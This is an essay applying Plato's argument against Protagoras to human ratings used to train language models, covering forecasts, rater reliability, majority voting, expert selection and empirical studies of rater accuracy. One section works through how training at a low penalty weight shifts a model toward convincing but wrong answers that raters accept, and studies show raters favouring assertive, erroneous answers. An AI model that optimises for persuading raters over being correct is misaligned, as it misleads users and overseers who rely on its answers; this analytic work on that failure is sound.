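None of these authors applies the argument to language models. The applications below to raters and reward models are inferences from it and need their own defence. In one respect the argument applies more easily to forecasts than to wine. Persuading a drinker that a wine is sweet may change how it tastes to him, but persuading a rater that the Bank of England will cut its interest rate by 31 March 2027 won't bring about a cut. Keeling lets Protagoras keep one case, in which someone with no prior opinion is won over and nobody turns out to be wrong, but that case has no counterpart with forecasts.

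Suppose a rater in October 2026 prefers the answer that gives an 80% chance of a cut to the one that gives 35%. Anyone who says ratings define correctness must specify when they do so. If a rating defines correctness as soon as it is given, the 80% forecast is correct whatever the Bank does. A single outcome would not have refuted that forecast anyway. But suppose raters preferred answers of 80% on a hundred similar questions, and only 35 of the events happened. All hundred preferred forecasts would still count as correct, so a forecaster could never learn from such a record that she was overconfident.

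Expert raters would add nothing either, because a former central banker who preferred 35% would be right for himself and the first rater would still be right for herself. If the pool of raters were the measure instead, the banker would have one vote, and his knowledge of the Bank would matter only if it persuaded other voters. A developer might reply that the banker makes the forecasts better without making them truer, as Protagoras said of the physician. The developer would then have to explain what makes them better. If it is that people will be happier with them after March, the banker has to predict what will please people then, and he can be right or wrong about that.

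The alternative is to let the rater's later judgement fix correctness. In April 2027 she looks back, knows what the Bank did, and says which answer she now thinks was better. This is more plausible, and it is compatible with Plato's examples, in which the trainer and the guest finally settle the question by ear and by taste. But on this view her October rating, which the developers trained on, was a prediction of her April verdict. That prediction may have been false, and someone else may have made a better one, so the rating is only evidence of which answer is correct.

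It is also unclear why April should be the date. If the reason is that she will know by then what the Bank has done, correctness depends mostly on the Bank's decision, and her verdict matters because she is responding to it. If she has not heard about the decision, her April opinion has no obvious advantage over her October one. Researchers who show raters a simulated outcome before asking for a verdict also assume that information about consequences improves a rating.

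A defender could avoid choosing a date by appealing to an ideal rater, someone with all the relevant information and unlimited time to think. But developers only have ratings from actual people, which could at best indicate what the ideal rater would say, so they would again be only evidence of correctness. It also doesn't help to reply that no judge persists through time, so that October's rating is correct for October and April's for April. Someone who must choose a mortgage in October needs an answer that will still look good once the payments fall due. If her April self is a different judge for whom different answers are correct, the October rating gives her no reason to expect that it will.

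*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that many ratings express no preference. A rater with no view about interest rates, for example, may click on the longer answer just to finish the task. If so, the recorded rating can be wrong about what the rater prefers, and the training data are only evidence of preferences, even before anyone asks whether the preferred answer is right about the Bank.

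This dilemma has the same limitation as Plato's argument. It shows only that a developer is inconsistent to let ratings define correctness while paying specialists because they rate more accurately. A developer could avoid the inconsistency by paying no specialists and claiming no accuracy. But a user who asks for a forecast because she doesn't know what will happen is also in Protagoras's position if she treats her own preference as the standard. She consults the model on the assumption that it may know better than she does.

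### The cook and the reward model

Plato's cook raises a difficulty even for a developer who cares only about whether people are satisfied. The guest judges her own enjoyment when she eats, but the cook may predict it better before the meal. Likewise, a rater may not be the best person to predict her own satisfaction.

Suppose a beginner is given two explanations of how to compute a median and prefers the shorter one, which covers only lists of odd length. A teacher who has watched many beginners expects her to regret the choice the next day, when she meets a list of four numbers and doesn't know what to do. If he is right, he has predicted her satisfaction better than she did, judged only by her own later opinion. A developer who wants satisfied users therefore has reason to ask the teacher as well as the beginner.

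The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Theodorus's immediate agreement that the cook knows better is not evidence that the cook does. A guest who has eaten the same dish many times may predict how much she will enjoy it better than a cook who has never met her. Researchers would have to measure, for each kind of question, whether teachers, editors or programs predict people's later satisfaction better than the people themselves do.

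A reward model is closer to Protagoras in the law court than to the cook. Protagoras claimed to foresee what would persuade listeners and taught orators, much as a reward model predicts what raters will like and is used to train a language model. In both cases the skill is real only if predictions can be wrong. Keeling observes that if every juror correctly predicted what would persuade him, Protagoras could predict no better and would have no basis for training orators. Developers likewise test a reward model on comparisons it has not seen, and they discard it if it predicts them badly.

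Forecasts about preferences are a problem for the view that preference defines correctness for every forecast. Suppose a model is asked whether most raters next week will prefer the first of two poems to the second. Today's raters prefer the answer "yes", perhaps because they like the first poem, but next week most raters choose the second. If today's preference made "yes" correct, then it was correct to say that most raters would prefer a poem that most of them rejected. A defender of the view can't object that this example relies on a standard other than preference, since the question was about preferences. She has to let next week's preferences overrule today's on this question, and so accept that today's raters can get at least one kind of forecast wrong.

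The comparison with Protagoras also shows how narrow the reward model's skill is. An advocate may know which speech will win over a jury without knowing whether the defendant committed the crime. In Plato's examples, the musician judges tuning better than the trainer but has no special authority on wine, and Keeling concludes that expertise in one field doesn't guarantee expertise in another. A reward model's skill is likewise limited to predicting what raters prefer and doesn't extend to forecasting what the Bank of England will do.

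### What survives the argument

Socrates does not extend the argument to present experience, where he says it is harder, and may be impossible, to prove people wrong. Keeling takes the argument to be compatible with a version of the doctrine on which all present perceptions are true, though Plato attacks that version later in the dialogue on other grounds. The argument therefore does not undermine raters' judgements such as "I like this poem" and "I find this tone kind". "I can follow this explanation" is less secure, because it may report how the explanation strikes the reader now or predict that she will be able to write the function herself tomorrow. Judgements of helpfulness are mostly predictions, since they concern what an answer will let someone do next.

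As it stands, the argument doesn't cover claims about the past either, such as who won an election twenty years ago. Socrates says that he need not yet argue about what is or has been pleasant to each person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Protagoras's suggestion that the past may be no more than what someone now remembers. A follower of Plato could point out that an answer about the election leads people to expect certain things in the archives, and that those expectations can turn out to be wrong. But the archives are evidence of who won and did not decide the election, so the extended argument can expose a mistake about the past without explaining what made it a mistake.

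The expertise objection applies to engineering claims because they are predictions. Keeling's example is that someone who can't say whether a bridge will bear the weight of cars isn't much of an engineer. The same applies to code. A rater who approves a median function expects it to return 2.5 when run on the list 1, 10, 2, 3. If it returns 3, she can see that her expectation was false. She would have to deny what she reads on the screen to insist that the function returned 2.5 *for her*.

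### Does it extend to pure mathematics?

A mathematical statement doesn't predict an event, so Plato's argument about the future doesn't directly apply to it. Before that argument begins, Socrates asks whether Theodorus must be a measure in geometry, or whether everyone can judge the sciences he excels in as well as he can. But none of the examples that follow come from geometry or arithmetic. The attempts below to extend the argument to mathematics are again inferences from Plato, not arguments he makes himself.

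Suppose a rater approves the answer that 2,047 is prime, meaning that its only divisors are 1 and itself. She has tried 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and none of them divides it exactly. The simplest extension treats her belief as a prediction that nobody will find another divisor. Then someone shows her that 23 × 89 = 2,047. She confirms the multiplication and withdraws her approval. As with the trainer and the music, her later judgement contradicts her earlier one.

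This argument works well for exposing mistakes, but less well for explaining what a mistake is. The number already had the factors 23 and 89 when she approved the answer that called it prime, and it would have had them if nobody had ever checked. Her prediction might also have come true only because everyone who checked made the same mistake. To rule that out, the prediction has to be about what people will find *if they calculate correctly*, and the word "correctly" assumes the standard that the argument was meant to establish. Some numbers are also so large that nobody may ever find their factors, in which case the prediction is never tested.

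Another extension leaves out time and relies on a conflict among beliefs that the rater holds at once. Once she has done the multiplication, she cannot consistently believe that 23 × 89 is 2,047, that a prime has no such factors, and that 2,047 is prime. Indexing truth to the believer does not remove the conflict, because all three beliefs are hers. A follower of Protagoras would have to say that all three are true for her, and so that 2,047 both is and is not prime for her. Calling an answer correct would then no longer rule out its being incorrect, and a rating that settled correctness in this sense could not help anyone choose between answers.

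But before she multiplied, she may have held no contradictory beliefs. Erginel reports Ketchum's suggestion that people may be said to believe the more obvious consequences of what they consciously believe. That might cover 2 × 3 = 6, but hardly 23 × 89 = 2,047 for someone who has never worked it out. To say she was already mistaken, one has to hold that the rules of arithmetic have consequences she had not yet noticed. Most people understand arithmetic this way, including the raters who check a sum. Protagoras would deny it, and the argument about the future gives him no independent reason to change his mind.

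Plato's original question about experts remains. People who disagree over whether 2,047 is prime usually agree once they see the factors, and the person who said "prime" gives way. Protagoras could say that a mathematician replaces a worse belief with a better one that is no truer. He could explain what "better" meant for food, because the healthy man enjoys his dinner. It is much harder to explain why believing that 2,047 is not prime is better, unless it is better because it is true. He might point to a practical use, such as a program that needs a prime number and fails when it receives 2,047. But then the answer "prime" has led someone to expect the program to work, so the argument about the future applies.

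## Treating ratings as evidence, and choosing expert raters

A rater may still be worth consulting even though she can approve a wrong answer. On the evidential view, her rating is a sign of correctness in the way that a thermometer's reading is a sign of temperature. The reading can be wrong, but people use it because it usually rises when the room gets warmer.

The strength of that sign depends on how often raters approve correct answers compared with incorrect ones. Suppose a rater approves 80% of working median functions and 40% of broken ones. If half the functions she sees work, then a function she approves has a two-in-three chance of working. If she approved 80% of both, perhaps because she only reads the comments, the chance would stay at one in two.

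The view therefore holds only if raters do better than chance and their mistakes don't all fall on the same questions. The answers must also not have been chosen for how well they please raters.

### What a majority adds

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how much a group of judges can improve on one. Suppose each of n raters picks the correct one of two answers with probability p, independently of the others, and n is odd. The probability that the majority is right is

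P(majority right) = Σ C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from (n+1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. With 11 raters, at least six must be right for the majority to be right. The sum is about 75% if each rater is right 60% of the time, and about 25% if each is right 40% of the time. In the second case, a developer would do better to ask a single rater. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% when p is above one half and 0% when p is below it.

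The number of raters would make no difference if the majority's preference defined correctness, because the majority would then be right every time.

The assumption that p is above one half can fail, because a rater with a misconception does worse than a coin toss. For example, a rater who thinks the median is always one of the numbers in the list will choose 3 over 2.5 as the median of 1, 10, 2, 3.

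### When raters make the same mistake

Condorcet's result also requires raters' errors to be independent. Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions, and 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, where a wrong answer looks better than the right one. Each rater is still right 60% of the time on average. The table compares this case with the two above.

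| Raters | Each right 60% on every question | Each right 40% on every question | Right 70% on most questions, 30% on a misleading quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

In the last column, adding raters makes the majority almost certain to be right on the ordinary questions but almost certain to be wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy can't rise above 75%. A developer who looked only at the raters' average accuracy would expect a panel of 101 to be right 98% of the time, and the panel's large majorities on the misleading questions would seem to confirm that estimate.

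Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate two effects of shared working conditions, one of which is a loss of precision. If raters work in groups of n and ratings within a group have correlation ρ, dividing the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent raters. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These values are illustrative, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

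The other effect is a bias, which remains even when raters are independent. Suppose a fifth of all ratings come from raters whose conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain style of answer. The overall preference for that style then rises by three percentage points, regardless of the number of ratings. If it rises from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits the data exactly gives the style a reward advantage of about 0.12.

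This bias raises the odds of the favoured answer over its rival by only 13% when the penalty weight β is 1, but more than triples them when β is 0.1. Developers therefore can't dismiss a bias just because it is small in the ratings. A low β magnifies raters' good judgements in the same way, so this isn't an argument for a high β.

### Answers selected to please

A rater can be reliable on the answers a model gives today and unreliable on the ones it gives after training, even if she judges them the same way. In an invented example, 50 out of 100 answers to technical questions are right, 45 are plainly wrong, and 5 are wrong but very convincing. Raters accept 80% of the right answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the convincing ones. About 82% of the answers they accept are right, so acceptance is good evidence of correctness.

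Developers then train the model on these verdicts, measuring scores from the threshold of acceptance, as in Rho and Lee's method. At β = 1, the optimal model multiplies the weight of each answer by its odds of acceptance. Those odds are 4 to 1 for right answers, 9 to 1 for convincing wrong ones and 1 to 9 for plainly wrong ones. Right answers rise to 80% of the model's output and convincing wrong ones to 18%, a change most users would call an improvement.

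Lowering β to 0.25 raises the odds to the fourth power. Convincing wrong answers then make up 72% of the output and right answers 28%. Only about 26% of the answers that raters accept are right, even though the raters judge exactly as before. Their accuracy on the original answers depended on those answers as well as on the raters, so developers would have to measure it again after training.

### Whether ratings are stable enough to measure anything

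Ratings could fail as evidence in a more basic way if raters had no settled view to report. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu tested this with a method from psychology. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from the data set that Anthropic published with its 2022 assistant. After some choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed the answer they had selected. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the other answer instead. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none.

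One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky "aside from the moon and the sun". The participant praised this rejected answer for "specific and accurate information".

Wu tested whether people notice a substitution, and an ordinary rating interface makes no substitutions, so this result does not mean that 91% of ratings are wrong. The participants saw no side-by-side comparison on the second page, and a swap counted as noticed only if they explicitly mentioned it. Some explanations fitted the original choice better than the text on the screen, so those participants had retained something of their first judgement. To find out whether a rating is stable, researchers would have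 to show the same person the same pair later and see whether the choice changes.

For factual answers, the study is more informative about explanations than about choices. The Lucifer case suggests that people can write a plausible justification for an answer they had just rejected, and praise its accuracy, without checking anything. Developers who ask raters to justify their verdicts, hoping to make them check the facts, may therefore be disappointed.

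The participants also agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time, when coin tosses would give 50%. Ratings with such low agreement can still be useful when combined. If each pair had a correct answer, and two independent raters were each right two times in three, they would agree 56% of the time. Eleven such raters would produce a correct majority about 88% of the time. Condorcet's method handles random instability better than it handles other problems with ratings, provided that developers collect several ratings per question.

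Wu's experiments with reward models support the same conclusion, with a caveat. Reversing a random 10% of the training labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% at random changed the model's ranking in about 20% of comparisons, while reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score changed it in 40%. Mistakes concentrated on close calls therefore do more harm than the same number scattered at random, and raters are least sure about close calls.

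The other study, *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), is the source of the 18.6% figure mentioned earlier. It found that some annotators contradicted themselves. One gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another. For requests that the researchers considered equivalent, about 71% of annotators' pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

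The figure of 18.6% rests on a weaker measure. The researchers measured each annotator's inconsistency by how widely their ratings varied among different prompts on the same theme, so a careful annotator who finds one question about self-harm dangerous and another harmless will also count as inconsistent. They then simulated panels of five annotators. Majority verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the panels contained only annotators from the more consistent half, and on 11 (7%) when they contained only annotators from the less consistent half. Only the sum of the two comes close to 18.6%. Some verdicts on borderline prompts would probably change between any two small panels.

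The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (2026), whose annotators were all based in the United States and saw only prompts, not answers, so the results have little bearing on factual accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expect more stable ratings where one answer is clearly better than another. A rater who can run the median function has a reason to give the same verdict next week. A rater who can't may be as unstable as the annotators who rated greetings, or may repeat the same wrong verdict every time, and a consistency check would detect only the instability.

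### How a novice can choose between experts

The obvious remedy for ignorant raters is to hire people who know the subject, but the developer has to be able to recognise them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described this difficulty in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice who hears two self-described experts contradict each other can't judge the dispute directly, because she lacks the knowledge she needs them for.

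Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts. The novice can listen to them argue, ask how many other experts agree with each, check their credentials, look for interests that might bias them, and examine their track records. Each has a weakness when a developer applies it to raters.

A novice watching a debate may not understand the premises, but she can notice that one speaker answers every objection quickly while the other hesitates. Goldman thinks this can be some evidence of knowledge, though the quick speaker may only have more practice at debating. Quickness is a poor guide for a developer choosing raters of persuasive text, because fluency could mislead the developer about the raters just as it misleads raters about answers.

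Counting how many people agree can mislead because they may share the same errors. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word, since they would agree whether or not he was right. It would add some if they would have noticed and rejected some of his mistakes. If ten economists all rely on one published forecast of interest rates, how much their agreement adds might depend on how many of its mistakes they would have caught.

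Credentials are the judgments of other experts, so using them to identify experts leaves open whether to trust those other experts. A novice who trusts a medical degree is trusting the examiners. She may have good reason to, but that reason can't be another credential.

Goldman puts most hope in track records, because anyone can later check some claims that only an expert can assess today. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation that an eclipse will occur at a given place and time, but she can go there then and see whether it gets dark. If the astronomer is repeatedly right, she has evidence of expertise without understanding the calculations.

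Plato's argument about the future also relied on later experience, but Goldman uses later experience to identify experts. This method is slow when results take years and helps little when they never arrive.

### Estimating reliability from the ratings themselves

Instead of looking for raters' track records, a developer might try to infer who is reliable from the ratings themselves. A rater who keeps disagreeing with everyone else is probably careless. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene turned this idea into a method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), with anaesthetists' assessments of patients as their example. Their method remains a standard way to combine labels when nobody knows the right ones.

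The method starts from a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority verdict. It then compares each rater's verdicts with those answers to estimate how often the rater accepts correct items and rejects incorrect ones. It recomputes the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the raters who now seem reliable, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

Weighting votes by the raters' estimated accuracy is sensible if the estimates are good. When raters are independent and their accuracies are known, the best weight for each vote on a question with two possible answers is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's probability of being right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, so one vote from the better rater outweighs five from raters like the other. A rater who is right 40% of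 the time gets about −0.4, so her vote counts in favour of the answer she rejects.

Agreement rates alone can't determine these accuracies. Two independent raters agree 56% of the time whether each is right two times in three or wrong two times in three. Dawid and Skene's method resolves this by starting from the assumption that most raters are better than chance. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. If either assumption fails, the method can assign high accuracy to the wrong raters.

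Suppose three crowdworkers and two programmers review 100 median functions. Forty work, 30 are obviously broken, and 30 fail only on lists of even length, like function A. Everyone judges the first 70 correctly. The crowdworkers test each of the remaining 30 on a list of five numbers and accept it, while the programmers also test it on a list of four and reject it.

The majority accepts all 30. Measured against the majority's verdicts, the crowdworkers seem to have made no mistakes, and the programmers seem to have rejected 30 of 70 working functions. The method therefore gives the crowdworkers more weight, which produces the same verdicts again, so its estimates stop changing. It puts the crowdworkers' accuracy at 100% and the programmers' overall accuracy at 70%, when the true figures are 70% for the crowdworkers and 100% for the programmers.

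Adding more crowdworkers wouldn't correct this, because they would make the same mistake. Testing 20 of the functions on even-length lists probably would, since about six of them would show the hidden flaw. The developer could then weight each rater by her record on those 20 functions and use the weights for the rest. Only the test results can show which group deserves more weight, because both groups are equally self-consistent.

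Short records can also make guessers look skilled. Someone who guesses on 20 two-choice questions has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least 12 right. If a developer tests 100 guessers and keeps those who score 60% or more, about 25 will pass. If each guesser answers 100 questions instead of 20, about three will pass.

### What specialist graders agree on

OpenAI did pay for specialists in two projects. For the benchmark in *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work, such as producing a legal memo or a spreadsheet. The professionals needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. Other specialists in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Comparisons took more than an hour on average, and graders had to explain their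 choices.

On the 220 tasks graded this way, two specialists agreed 71% of the time. The measure counts a tie against a win as half an agreement, and two people choosing a winner at random would score 50%. An automated grader agreed with the specialists 66% of the time. It did worse on output from capable OpenAI models, the models most closely related to it. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

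The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that graders rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Slides that the same team prepared for a 2026 conference, also titled *GDPval*, put the top model at roughly 74%. This is a large gain, but graders also considered structure, style and appearance, so neither figure is a rate of correctness. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for the look of its documents, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, including correct calculations.

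The result of a comparison also depends on who grades it. In another check in the paper, OpenAI asked more specialists to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of their ratings, they thought the model's work was actually better, and in about 29% they considered it bad or catastrophic. A loss could therefore mean anything from a dangerous error to a slight difference in polish that another expert would have judged the other way.

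According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, and a language model, GPT-4.1, checked answers against them. A criterion might require that an answer recommend emergency care. Because the physicians write the criteria before anyone sees the answer, a fluent answer is less likely to change what they ask for. But HealthBench lets good points compensate for bad ones. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of its 30 criteria, though an answer with a serious mistake can still pass.

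Physicians also graded a sample of HealthBench answers themselves, deciding whether each answer met a stated criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, although most cases had only two graders. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders barely changed the rate of disagreement.

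Most of the variation, 82%, came from how particular physicians reacted to particular cases, or from chance, rather than from overall differences between physicians or criteria. With so few graders per case and no repeat ratings, the data can't separate a real difference of opinion from a physician who would have answered differently the next day. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, but no higher than usual when medicine had no settled answer. This is encouraging for the evidential view, since developers can fix missing information more easily than medical uncertainty.

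Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when they graded within their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Agreement is also an indirect measure of expertise, because two cardiologists could agree on the same outdated advice.

Results from OpenAI's later benchmark for clinical work, HealthBench Professional, are hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that physicians' answers scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 63.4% for the new model and 62.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI built the benchmark, ran the comparison and used GPT-5.4 to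 grade the Claude models' answers.

The models may give better clinical advice than the physicians did, or physicians may leave out points that a colleague wouldn't need but that earn credit under the criteria. OpenAI adjusts the newer scores for length, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Choosing between these explanations would require evidence about patients, such as whether the recommended treatment worked. A larger panel of physicians could only report which answers physicians prefer.

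### Subject knowledge and forecasting skill

Developers can test their experts more easily on forecasts, because everyone can eventually see the outcomes. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on tens of thousands of forecasts he had collected over nearly two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They clearly beat a group of undergraduates. But they forecast no better in their own field than well-informed outsiders, and most of them did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

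Some knowledge helps, but beyond a certain point more of it seemed to add little. How the experts thought mattered more than what they had studied. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The most prominent experts tended to be less accurate, which is a problem for anyone who would recruit raters by reputation.

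Tetlock's questions were mostly about distant and unusual political events, so his result shouldn't be extended to every profession. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, partly because they find out the next day whether it rained, while an economist who predicts a recession in three years doesn't get such quick feedback.

In a later project, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers selected people by their results. Their Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to compete in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year they identified the most accurate 2% or so and called them superforecasters. On the whole, these people stayed near the top the following year. If they had merely been lucky, most would have fallen back towards the average, like the lucky guessers in the 20-question test. Few were specialists in the subjects they forecast.

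*Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) found much weaker evidence that superforecasters beat experts than people often assume. A commonly cited claim is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. That figure comes from comparing a forecasting project's best statistical method for combining forecasts with a prediction market in which the analysts traded. When the project's own forecasters used a market, they did about as well as the analysts, so much of the advantage came from how the forecasts were combined.

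In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics to forecast the same questions. Its follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), scored the questions that had been resolved and found no significant difference in overall accuracy. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%.

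Subject knowledge may have helped a little on that question, though both groups thought the event unlikely. A few AI questions can't show which group forecasts better, even on AI, because a single surprise about the speed of progress would affect all the questions. The comparison doesn't support a rule that developers should always prefer specialists or always prefer superforecasters.

For the question about the Bank of England, a former central banker's career is therefore a reason to consult him, but his past interest rate forecasts would be a better one, provided someone has scored them against what the Bank did, for example with the Brier score. Even a good record would show only that he can produce accurate probabilities himself. A rater has to read two finished answers, one of them perhaps written to persuade, and pick the more accurate. To find out whether he can do that, a developer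 would have to record his picks and check them against the Bank's later decisions.

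## What raters approve in technical answers, and what checks show

Researchers have to wait for the outcome before they can check ratings of a forecast, but they can check technical answers on the same day they collect the ratings. They can run the code or look up the facts, then count how often the raters were right.

### Two studies from 2023

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook factual errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and explain everyday tasks such as making sloe gin. Hidden instructions told the models to give some answers assertively and others cautiously. Crowdworkers, who were free to look facts up, then marked the answers they thought contained a factual error. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate how many errors there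 really were.

| Style of answer | Answers in which crowdworkers saw a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. They saw the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the least accurate style. Cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and said they weren't strictly unbiased, so their percentages are rough. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to the small sample.

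In a separate experiment, crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score, and factual errors again lowered the score only a little. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it far more.

For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They compared its answers with the accepted human ones and with documentation, and found at least one error in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. They then showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, up to eight of the questions, each with ChatGPT's answer and the human one. The programmers had 20 minutes in all. They could search the web and run code, but couldn't look for the question on Stack Overflow.

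The raters failed to recognise a wrong answer 39% of the time. Their ratings still carried some information. On average, they gave the human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2, and they preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons.

When the programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so choosing among its answers at random would have given a wrong one about 63% of the time. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 63% and 77% could be chance. But there is no sign that they chose its answer mainly when it was right.

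Developers replaced the models in both studies long ago, so the error rates are outdated. The findings about raters may be less outdated, since a more accurate model doesn't make people better at spotting its remaining mistakes.

### Tests since 2025

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines in a program that state what must be true at that point. For example, an assertion after a median function might state that the result lies between the smallest and largest numbers in the list. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. They therefore accepted about half of the incorrect assertions. If half the assertions a programmer sees are correct, one that she accepts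 has about a 59% chance of being correct, compared with 50% before she judged it.

Confidence was a poor guide among scientists too. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected their accounts of checking code that a model had written for them. About 53% of the accounts mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The scientists' confidence in their verdict had no reliable connection with how they had checked the code, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task.

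Raters do better with help from a language model and a retrieval system. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of producing preference data. On objective tasks such as mathematics and coding, people scored 81% without tools and 93% with this help. On subjective tasks the help made less difference, raising the score from 76% to 84%. This pattern makes sense if the help consists largely of checking facts.

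A rater who can't check a claim may look at whether it has a source. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed visitors' votes on answers from models that could search the web, and estimated how much each kind of citation added to an answer's appeal. Irrelevant citations added almost as much (a weight of 0.27) as citations that supported the claim (0.29).

Raters were more discerning in two studies of questions about research. In *SciArena* (2025), voters clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, and preferred fewer but more varied citations. Someone who knows a field may recognise an irrelevant paper from its title, which would explain part of the contrast. But a careful reader can spot a mismatch with the reference list without knowing the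 field.

Raters of code can sometimes watch the program run before they vote, which helps them judge whether it works, but they also respond to other qualities. Across 31 models, *SWE-IF* (2025) found that combining how often a model's code passed tests with how well it followed style instructions predicted people's preferences much better than either measure alone.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from BigCodeArena, a site where visitors compare two programs after seeing them run. About 41% of model pairs there were nearly tied, compared with 18% on a general site for comparing chatbots. The paper attributes this to people also caring about readability, efficiency and design, which a successful run doesn't establish. Alternatively, the ten models may have been about equally good at programming, which votes alone can't rule out.

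*WebCraftBench* (2026) introduced an automatic tester for web applications and compared its verdicts with human votes on 197 pairs of applications. The verdicts and votes agreed on 85% of all pairs, and on all but one of the 50 pairs that the tester rated furthest apart. In that pair, one application had a polished design but crashed when someone used its main function, while the other looked plainer but worked. The human rater preferred the one that crashed, perhaps because they never reached the crash or thought the design mattered more.

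The researchers had asked six more people to review the votes and correct careless ones, and they treated the reviewed votes as the ground truth for judging their tester, so that disagreement counted against the tester. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also used human preferences to validate an automatic judge, in this case a language model that scored answers for correctness. Raters agreed with it in 41 of the 57 comparisons where they had a preference. Neither figure can show how often raters recognise a correct answer, because a disagreement may be the rater's mistake or the machine's.

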